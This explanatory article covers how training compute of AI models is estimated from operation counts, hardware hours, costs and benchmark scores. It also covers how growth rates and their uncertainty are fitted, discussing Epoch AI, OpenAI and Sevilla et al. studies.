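The number format affects only the hardware calculation. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count every operation equally, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic can have the same training compute as a run in 32-bit arithmetic, even though the 32-bit run takes much longer on the same chips.

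Utilisation falls below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory, results from other chips, and earlier calculations. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical of large distributed runs. The published values it collected include 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. An analyst who assumes 40 per cent for a run between those two values will be wrong by a factor of at most 1.6, so utilisation alone rarely causes a serious error in an estimate for a large, well-run project.

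The two methods can disagree for small models. The European Commission estimates that a language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. By the rule of six, a model of that size would have to process more than 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The largest dataset among the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below 50 per cent utilisation or the hours include other work, such as running a larger model to produce training material. Comparing the two methods exposes errors of this kind.

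Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation, because it covers any training technique and a regulator can check it without seeing the model's design. They also suggest that developers report both figures, with the geometric mean as the official total.

### Inference from cost

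If a developer reveals roughly what a model cost to train, dividing that cost by the hourly price of one chip gives the number of chip-hours. The hardware calculation then converts chip-hours into compute, with the same uncertainties about format and utilisation. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the training compute of Mistral Large, a French language model, at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, based on its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips.

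The estimate is less certain when the cost is vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million, at $3 per H100-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, the total in 16-bit arithmetic is 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. With $50 million, $2 per H100-hour and 50 per cent utilisation, it is 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about six times as much, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double that. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the model, near the geometric mean of its range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

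The price of compute is especially hard to estimate for companies that own their chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points to a big difference between what technology companies pay internally and what customers pay for the same compute. When an executive mentions a cost, it may also be unclear whether it covers only the final run or the whole project, including staff and experiments.

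### Inference from benchmark scores

For some models, the developer discloses nothing useful about the design, the hardware or the cost. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

It first collects benchmark results for models with known training compute. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, of score against compute. A common form is

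*s* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *s* is the score, *x* the logarithm of compute, *a* the score from guessing and *b* the maximum. The other two constants set the steepness of the curve and the position of its midpoint. Solving for *x* turns a score into an estimate of compute:

*x* = *x*<sub>0</sub> + (1/*k*) × ln((*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *s*)).

Epoch AI does this for every available benchmark and takes the median. When it has information about the developer's hardware, it combines that with the median.

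The curve flattens near its ends, so scores on benchmarks that are very easy or very hard for a model are little help in estimating its training compute. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25 per cent. By the formula, one percentage point at a score of 97 on such a test corresponds to more than six times as many orders of magnitude of compute as one point near the middle of the curve.

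To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute was known, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared its predictions with the true values. In one test it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 |
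| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 |

The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is surprisingly small for a method that uses no information about the training, but it was calculated from seven predictions for three groups of related models. All of these models come from developers who publish their data, whereas the method is meant for models from developers who do not.

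Five of the seven estimates are too high. The method cannot distinguish a model that used more compute from one that used it more efficiently, and the largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But algorithms keep improving, and Epoch AI declined to apply the curves to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later Google model, because the result would probably have been too high.

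The method does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. This extra computation during inference raises their scores, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for o1 or its successor o3. It judges only that both probably exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, since OpenAI had the chips and is likely to have started from a model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-4o. Several estimates for models released since 2024 are disputed for the same reason.

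Any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute must exclude compute estimates derived from benchmark scores, because those estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI's database records the estimation method for each model so that users can remove these estimates.

### How accurate the estimates are

OpenAI aimed for its 2018 estimates to be correct within a factor of two to three. For the pre-2012 systems it added in 2019, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because old papers often omit the computing details. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of a factor of two after applying both main methods to a few papers and finding differences of about that size. Such differences are an imperfect measure of error, since both methods can rely on the same mistaken report.

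Epoch AI now grades each entry by the uncertainty of its compute estimate. With 90 per cent confidence, a "Confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. An estimate that lacks only the utilisation is normally Confident. If the number format is also unreported, the estimate can move to Likely, and if the training time and hardware are guesses, it is usually Speculative. The database has entries with wider grades because it now includes many models that earlier studies would have left out for lack of information, not because the work has become less careful since 2018.

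One confidence grade covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented training compute can therefore have a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown.

The grades are also coarse. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry, which implies a range from about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The top of that range is about ten times what the reported chips could have done at full speed, so the grade makes sense only if it allows for the leak being wrong. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP grades the same estimate "low-precision", which is better than "speculative", the grade it keeps for weaker cases.

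A threefold error is serious when comparing two models or checking one against a legal threshold. It matters much less when fitting a growth rate to hundreds of models, as long as the errors do not drift in one direction over time.

### What the final run leaves out

All these methods estimate the compute of the final training run, so they leave out the earlier runs that developers use to choose settings such as the number of layers. Erben and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that experiments, much like earlier published research, advance the field as a whole and do not belong to one model.

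Counting experiments as well as the final training run can change which of two models appears to have used more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole.

A quick estimate from the pre-training data leaves out the later stages of training. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI counts the compute used to train any existing model that becomes a component of a new one, but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

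For some systems, the final training run is hard to separate from the search that led to it. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, used one network to design others and trained 12,800 candidates. OpenAI counted all of them to get the 22 petaflop/s-days in the table above. A strict final-run count would include only one candidate and give less than 0.002 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's choice is reasonable because the search was the system, but it makes the estimate more than 10,000 times larger.

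A similar question for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is whether to count the compute used to generate its training data. The program learned from games against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP and learning from it took about 10<sup>11</sup>. They count both because the games depended on the state of the program at the time and would have been of little use for training a different program. Leaving out the games would reduce the total by a factor of more than 500.

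### Small models trained on a larger model's outputs

Many small language models learn partly from text or predictions that a larger model produced, a technique called distillation. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. There is no agreement on how much of the teacher's compute should count toward the student's training compute.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens of exercises, and the company trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on the best tenth. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token.

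| What counts towards the student | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| … and generating the text it learned from | 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| … and generating the discarded text | 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| … and training the teacher | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The totals differ by a factor of about 900, and only the last is above the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

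Under the European Commission's guidelines, this student's training compute would be 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That total includes generating the text, even samples that the developer throws away, but not training the teacher. It also excludes generating text that is publicly accessible, because nobody could reliably tell that text apart from other public data. The company could reduce the official total to 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> by publishing the exercises, without changing the model.

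Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the compute used to generate text that another developer could reuse, whether or not the text is public. They reason that such text resembles any other dataset, and that nobody counts the effort that went into human writing. They would include the teacher's calculations when these depend on the student's current state and have no other use. They acknowledge that excluding reusable text is in tension with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

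Excluding the teacher's training compute from each student's total avoids counting the same operations dozens of times when one teacher is used to train dozens of students. It also avoids making the students look like frontier models, which most of them are not. However, much of a student's ability may come from its teacher, so the student's own total is a poor guide to what it can do. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to divide the teacher's compute according to how much the student gained.

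How the student model's compute is counted matters little for a trend in the largest training runs, as long as the teacher model has its own entry in the database. If the company never announces the teacher, the largest run is missing from the data whichever way the student's compute is counted.

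## Fitting a growth rate and its uncertainty

Analysts find the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each system's estimated training compute against its release date. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, but the uncertainty is harder to judge because the published intervals cover only some of the possible sources of error.

### From compute estimates to a doubling time

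Four well-known models illustrate the steps: AlexNet, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 3, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The figure for AlexNet is OpenAI's count of operations, converted to FLOP. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This estimate comes from *Compute-intensive models*, a table of the largest training runs, and is based partly on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips.

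The first step is to take the logarithm of each compute figure. Without logarithms, Grok 3 would determine the result almost alone, because it used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4 and a billion times as much as AlexNet. The second step is to write each release date as a decimal year, using the middle of the month, and then subtract the average date (2020.36) from each date and the average logarithm (23.28) from each logarithm.

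| Model | Date *x* | Compute (FLOP) | *y* = log<sub>10</sub> of compute | *x* minus average | *y* minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012.71 | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17.67 | −7.65 | −5.61 |
| GPT-3 | 2020.38 | 3.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 23.48 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 2023.21 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25.32 | 2.85 | 2.04 |
| Grok 3 | 2025.13 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 26.66 | 4.77 | 3.38 |

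The usual method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope *b* is the sum of the products of the last two columns, divided by the sum of the squares of the date column:

*b* = 64.9 / 89.4 ≈ 0.73 orders of magnitude a year.

The fitted slope of 0.726 means that compute grows by a factor of 10<sup>0.726</sup> ≈ 5.3 a year and doubles every 3.61 / 0.726 ≈ 5.0 months.

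The line fits these points very well. GPT-3 lies above it by a factor of 1.5, and the other three lie less than 20 per cent below it. The close fit results from how the models were selected and is weak evidence about the field as a whole. GPT-4 and Grok 3 were the first models in Epoch AI's data to pass 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and models picked from near the top of the field will tend to line up. A full sample of milestone systems also includes small, clever projects, so it is much more scattered. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, a typical system lay about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the fitted line, a factor of roughly 60.

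Because the fit uses logarithms, the line follows the geometric mean of the systems' training compute at each date. It does not measure the compute of the year's largest model or the total compute that developers used, either of which can grow at a different rate.

### How errors in the estimates change the slope

An error in one estimate changes the slope by an amount that depends on the model's release date. Tripling a compute figure adds 0.48 to its logarithm, which changes the slope by 0.48 times the model's distance from the average date, divided by 89.4. GPT-3 came out almost exactly at the average date, so tripling its figure raises the line but barely changes the slope. AlexNet's release date is the furthest from the average, so an error in its estimate changes the slope the most.

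| Change to the data | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| AlexNet tripled | 0.68 | 4.8× | 5.3 months |
| GPT-3 tripled | 0.73 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| GPT-4 tripled | 0.74 | 5.5× | 4.9 months |
| Grok 3 tripled | 0.75 | 5.6× | 4.8 months |
| All four tripled | 0.73 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Overestimate growing steadily from none in 2012 to 3× in 2025 | 0.76 | 5.8× | 4.7 months |
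| Overestimate growing steadily from none in 2012 to 10× in 2025 | 0.81 | 6.4× | 4.5 months |

Tripling GPT-4's figure shortens the doubling time by about three days. The effect is smaller in a real dataset because the divisor grows with every model added, and with hundreds of models a single threefold error has a negligible effect. Tripling every figure leaves the slope unchanged. Similarly, counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two would halve every total without changing the growth rate, as long as analysts did so throughout.

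The last two rows show the dangerous case, an error that grows steadily over time. Such an error changes the slope of the fitted line, and adding more models to the dataset doesn't reduce this effect. An overestimate that reached a factor of ten by 2025 would make true growth of 5.3× a year appear to be 6.4×, and an underestimate of the same size would make it appear to be 4.4×.

Some drift of this kind is plausible, because analysts could work out AlexNet's compute from its paper but have only leaks, executives' remarks or benchmark scores for many recent models. Epoch AI's benchmark method, which applies only to recent systems, mostly overestimated compute in its test. But secrecy could equally lead analysts to miss compute, such as that used in long post-training. The direction of the overall error is unknown, though a tenfold error across the whole recent sample would be surprising.

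### The bootstrap

Even with perfect estimates, the slope would depend on which systems happened to be in the sample. The bootstrap measures this by treating the sample as a stand-in for the whole field and drawing from it repeatedly. Sevilla and colleagues used it in 2022 as follows:

1. Draw models at random from the dataset until the new sample is as large as the original, putting each model back after drawing it. Some models then appear two or three times, and on average a little over a third do not appear at all.
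2. Multiply each compute estimate by its own random factor between one-half and two. The distribution is uniform on the logarithmic scale, so raising an estimate by a given ratio is as likely as lowering it by that ratio.
3. Fit the line and record the slope.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 slopes, and put them in order. The middle 95 per cent form the 95 per cent confidence interval.

For their 98 models from 2010 to 2022, this gave a doubling time between 5.0 and 6.2 months.

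The random factor in the second step represents uncertainty in the compute estimates and has little effect on the result. A factor between one-half and two has a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude, much less than the scatter among models, so it increases the variance by only a per cent or two. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from real differences between systems released at about the same time. Because the factor is drawn separately for each model and centred on one, it cannot represent an error that many estimates share or one that grows over time.

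### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval shows how much the slope would vary across samples of the same size drawn in the same way. Its most important limit is that it assumes the sampling method was right. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI applied the same method to the same database over the same years and got growth of 4.1× a year for all notable models (90 per cent interval 3.7× to 4.6×) and 5.3× for frontier models (4.9× to 5.7×). The two intervals don't overlap, but neither is wrong, because they describe different groups of models. Anyone who took the first interval as the uncertainty about growth in AI training compute as a whole would be too confident.

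Resampling also cannot add models missing from the data, such as unannounced ones and those without a compute estimate. If the share or kind of missing models changed between 2012 and 2024, all 1,000 resamples have the same bias.

The interval also treats decisions made before the fit as fixed. Sevilla and colleagues removed models whose compute was more than two standard deviations below that of others from around the same time, which excluded 5 of their 123 systems. Many of these came from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. The researchers say they first decided by eye which models were outliers, then set a threshold to match. The choice is reasonable for five models, but the interval does not include uncertainty about which models to exclude.

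The simple bootstrap treats the models as independent, but often they aren't. A company may release three sizes of one model on the same day, trained on the same cluster, and its next model usually builds on the last. A hundred such models contain less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole families or developers instead of single models would test this.

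Finally, the interval depends on the assumption that the trend is a straight line. If growth sped up halfway through the period, the bootstrap would still return a narrow interval around an average rate that was too high for the first half and too low for the second.

### Testing for a change in the trend

Epoch AI tested that assumption in 2024 by fitting three other shapes to its 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024. One was a bent line, with two slopes that meet at a break date. Another was a line with a jump, whose two parts need not meet. For both, a program tried the possible break dates and kept the best-fitting one that left at least ten models on each side.

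The third was hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A common form is

log *C* = *a* − *b* × log(*t*\* − *t*),

where *C* is compute and *t* the date. On a logarithmic chart the curve gets steeper and steeper and reaches infinity at the date *t*\*. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but a hyperbola can describe a period of steady acceleration.

A more flexible shape always fits the existing data at least as well as a straight line that it contains as a special case, so a closer fit proves nothing by itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) handles this by charging for each number that the fit can adjust. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every shape,

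BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* × ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of models, RSS the sum of squared distances from the line or curve, and *k* the number of adjustable parameters. Lower is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter costs ln 333 ≈ 5.8 points, and it pays for itself only if it reduces the squared distances by at least 1.7 per cent.

In cross-validation, the analyst divides the models into ten groups, fits the line to nine of them, and measures the error in predicting the compute of the models in the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each group has been left out once. A line whose shape reflects noise will predict the left-out models badly.

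| Shape | BIC | Compared with straight line | Resamples in which BIC preferred it | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1351.9 | – | – | 3.27 |
| Bend | 1358.1 | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 |
| Jump | 1361.3 | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 1354.5 | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 |

The straight line has the best BIC, which is the main reason to keep describing growth as steadily exponential. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, gives a rough scale for BIC differences: below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong. On that scale, the evidence against the bend is strong and the evidence against the hyperbola is weak. Lohn's own test on models near the compute record gave a difference of 32 in favour of a bend, with growth slowing among the largest models.

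The case against acceleration is weaker than the BIC column suggests. Cross-validation slightly favours the hyperbola, though a gap of 0.03 is negligible when the bootstrap interval for each error runs from about 2.8 to 3.7. The bend beat the straight line in 42 per cent of the resamples. That percentage is probably too high, because a resample repeats some models and a flexible shape can bend towards the repeated points. The problem is clear for the jump, whose disadvantage of 9.5 points in the real data is larger than the upper end of its bootstrap interval, 9.0.

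The size of the penalty is also debatable. Epoch AI ran a chi-squared test, which estimates how often steady growth with random scatter would produce an apparent improvement as large as the one observed. The result was about 1 per cent for the bend and 8 per cent for the hyperbola. These values match the BIC differences only if Epoch AI penalized the bend for three extra parameters. A bend adds two, a second slope and a date, and with that count its BIC would be within half a point of the straight line's. A larger penalty is reasonable because trying every possible date gives the bent line many chances to fit noise. But since the result depends on how the parameters are counted, the BIC comparison does not firmly reject the bend.

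The best-fitting bend is an acceleration to 5.6× a year from December 2018. Its interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.9× to more than 100,000×, and the break date could be anywhere from November 2013 to October 2023. The absurd upper limit arises when the program puts the break close to the end of the data and fits a slope to a handful of models from a few months. (Epoch AI's column headings call these 90 per cent intervals, while the text above the tables says 80 per cent.)

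Other evidence in the same study is also consistent with an acceleration. For notable models released between 2010 and June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year, with an interval of 2.7× to 3.8×, compared with 4.1× a year for the whole period to May 2024. Growth was even slower before 2010, which Epoch AI notes could mean that growth accelerated smoothly over the longer history.

The models are too scattered around the trend line for the data to settle whether growth accelerated. If growth rose from 3.2× to 5.6× a year at the end of 2018, the typical model would be about 1.3 orders of magnitude above the old line by May 2024, which is less than the usual distance between an individual model and the line. Epoch AI therefore concluded that none of the alternatives was robustly better than simple exponential growth, but that it could not rule out an acceleration.

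### Why short windows mislead

A growth rate fitted to only the last year or two can be very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4× a year from February 2022 to May 2024, almost the same as the long-run rate, but with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. That interval runs from a doubling every 20 months, about the pace before 2010, to a doubling every 3.4 months, the pace OpenAI estimated in 2018. The data are consistent with the long-run trend having continued, but they don't rule out much slower or faster growth.

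The width follows from the geometry of the fit. If *n* models with a typical scatter of *s* are spread evenly over *W* years, the standard error of the slope is about

*s* × √12 / (*W* × √*n*).

For a hundred models over 27 months with a scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the slope is 0.28 orders of magnitude a year, and the 90 per cent interval is the slope plus or minus 0.46. Epoch AI's interval, converted to the same units, is plus or minus 0.45. Halving the window doubles the error even if the number of models stays the same, and offsetting that takes four times as many models. To measure growth over those 27 months as precisely as over the whole period since 2010, Epoch AI would have needed 80 to 90 times as many models as it had.

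The 2022 results show the same effect over longer windows. For 2010 to 2022, the fitted line accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in log compute (R<sup>2</sup>). For 2016 to 2022, it accounted for only 33 per cent, and the interval for the doubling time widened to 4.9–10.0 months.

Growth rates based on only two consecutive years are even less reliable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) found that the median training compute of notable models rose 47.8-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributed the first increase to the arrival of large language models and used the second as its growth rate. Choosing the first instead would have given a rate 35 times as high. Over the two years combined, the median grew about 8× a year. Much of the variation must come from changes in which models entered the list, since no developer's budget grows this unevenly.

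Short windows are also more sensitive to drift in the estimates. An overestimate that grows to a factor of three over 12 years raises the fitted yearly growth factor by about 10 per cent. If the same error builds up over 27 months, it makes a true growth rate of 4.4× a year look like 7.2×.

The database is also still incomplete for the most recent months. Epoch AI generally adds major models within two weeks of their release but others only periodically, so large models are overrepresented in the newest part of the sample, which biases the fitted growth rate upwards. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) dealt with this by leaving out 2024 and fitting their model to 296 systems from 2017 to 2023. They found that the total training compute of all the models in the data grew 6.3× a year over that period. Models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about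 90 per cent of the total in 2023, so this figure mainly reflects the biggest runs, and it also rises when more developers start training models. It is therefore not evidence that growth in the typical model's compute had accelerated.

### Why record-setting models are a poor basis for a fit

Record-setting models show the most compute anyone could use at each date, and there are few of them to check, but a growth rate fitted to so few models is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues had between seven and ten records in each of their three periods. For 2016 to 2022, their interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

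A single project can change the estimated growth rate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and according to Epoch AI the next model at a similar scale, Google's Meena, came only in 2020. With both in the data, few later models count as records, and the doubling time is 8.5 months according to the table in the 2022 paper and about a year according to its text. Leaving them out adds four other models to the records and shortens the doubling time to 7.5 months.

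This dependence also undermines the bootstrap, which resamples the seven records as if they were a fixed set. If AlphaGo Zero had never existed, the set of records would have been different. The interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months, though wide, does not account for this.

Errors in the compute estimates also stop canceling out when the sample includes only record-setting models. In a full sample, overestimates for some models tend to offset underestimates for others. In a sample of records, a model with overestimated compute is more likely to qualify, and it then excludes genuine records that come after it, while a model with underestimated compute may be left out unnoticed.

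Record training compute can rise even when the typical model doesn't change. Suppose the logarithm of compute followed a fixed normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude, and the number of models released each year rose from 10 to 100. The expected maximum for the year would rise by about 1.7 orders of magnitude because there were more draws. The true effect is likely smaller because real budgets are limited, but it raises the measured growth in records whenever the number of models released each year is increasing.

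Hand-picked series have similar problems. When Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it got growth of 10.9× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. A fit to all of OpenAI's top models gave 5.3×. The four models at the start of this section also gave 5.3×, but with so few points the agreement is mostly luck.

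## What the main studies found, from 3.4 months to about six

The first published estimates were far apart. OpenAI put the doubling time of training compute at 3.4 months in 2018, and three years later a blog post argued that growth had almost stopped. Later analyses of larger datasets give 5.4 to 6.2 months. Much of the early disagreement comes from the choice of systems, and some from how the compute of a single Go program was counted.

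### OpenAI's estimates of 2018 and 2019

OpenAI's analysis covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Over those five years training compute rose 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, which gave the doubling time of 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced about a sixfold increase.

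The first and last systems alone give the same doubling time. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, and 61 months divided by 18.2 is 3.4 months. The result is therefore sensitive to the estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI's trend also describes only the most compute-intensive projects. An appendix to the post lists influential results that needed little compute, including the transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero came out four months later and, by OpenAI's count, used nearly 20,000 times as much. Later studies of milestone systems include the transformer, which OpenAI left out of its trend.

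OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most projects trained on one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 chips, which were also faster, but adding more brought diminishing returns. Larger batches of examples, automated searches for network designs and Google's specialised chips then increased the amount of computing power that projects could use effectively, at least for some applications.

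In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum with ten older results, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. Training compute doubled about every two years up to 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. The "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, had little visible effect on the trend. OpenAI thought the slow growth probably reflected both the limits of available computers and a reluctance to spend more on experiments.

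The old estimates are rough, but their errors affect the doubling time less because the period is so long. Doubling every two years for 53 years adds about eight orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time from 24 months to only about 21 or 27.

### The apparent stall after 2018

Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. It estimated that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues summarise this result as a doubling time of more than two years.

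Lyzhov estimated that returning to OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The factor of 100 looks low, because doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero until April 2021, when Lyzhov's post appeared, gives about 3,500 times GPT-3's compute. No developer had used close to either amount.

The post showed that OpenAI's rate had not continued at the top of the field. It was much weaker evidence about milestone systems as a whole, because it compared only a few very large projects. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an interim analysis from the same year, fitted 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021 and found a doubling time of 6.2 months. The two results are compatible because, if the largest projects stop growing while the others catch up, the trend across all systems still rises.

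### The 2022 study and its three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They estimated compute by the same two methods as OpenAI, but they say in their summary of the paper that they often assumed a utilisation of 10 per cent, whereas OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent. This difference does not affect the growth rate if it applies equally to all years.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history into three eras. In the Pre Deep Learning Era, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law. The Deep Learning Era began around 2010, when growth became much faster. The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015, when a few companies started training models with far more compute than other models of the time. The Deep Learning Era trend continued among the remaining systems, which the paper calls regular-scale.

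| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| All | 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 |
| Regular-scale, summary table | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Regular-scale, detailed table | 2010 to 2022 | 77 | 5.6 months | 5.1–6.2 |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

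The two regular-scale rows have almost the same doubling time but very different intervals, and the summary row probably contains a mistake. Its fitted line rises from 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which over 12 years would mean a doubling time of more than 12 months. The line in the detailed table ends at 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which fits a doubling time of 5.6 months. The summary row may come from a fit that stopped around 2016, which would also explain its wide interval. The narrower interval is the better one to quote for the full period.

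The paper also gives three doubling times for the first era: 21.3 months in the table, "roughly every 20 months" in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion. The 18-month figure may come from converting a rounded slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. All three lie well inside the interval, and 19 systems spread over 58 years are too few to distinguish between them.

#### Why the second era starts in 2010

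Many histories date the deep-learning boom from AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues argue that the features that made AlexNet important had appeared earlier:

- Models at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, and by 2010 researchers had trained networks with up to nine hidden layers, against AlexNet's eight.
- Researchers had pointed out the value of graphics chips for machine learning in 2005 and were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006.
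- Neural networks had already beaten the best earlier results on handwritten digits, on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*, and in a competition to recognise traffic signs.

The history of speech recognition also supports this, since deep learning became the dominant approach there between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in September 2012.

The choice of start year hardly affects the estimates. Starting the later era in 2012 instead of 2010 removes seven systems from it and changes its doubling time from 5.6 months to 5.7, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7. The doubling time for the first era falls from 21.3 months to 19.6. The systems of 2010 and 2011 lie close to where the two trends meet, so they fit either one. The slope changes around this time without a sudden jump, so the data are not enough to date the transition to a single year.

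#### How the study separated large-scale models

The third era is harder to establish because it depends on separating large-scale models from the rest. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye. They then looked for a rule that would reproduce their selection, and settled on counting a model as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it.

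A rule like this will always find some large-scale models, even if there is only one population. In a normal distribution, 22 per cent of values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. In the paper's data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of the 79 systems, or 24 per cent, count as large-scale. At the lowest threshold the researchers tried, 0.54, the share is 39 per cent, compared with an expected 29 per cent. That difference could be a sign of a real cluster of large models, but the evidence is weak because there are so few systems.

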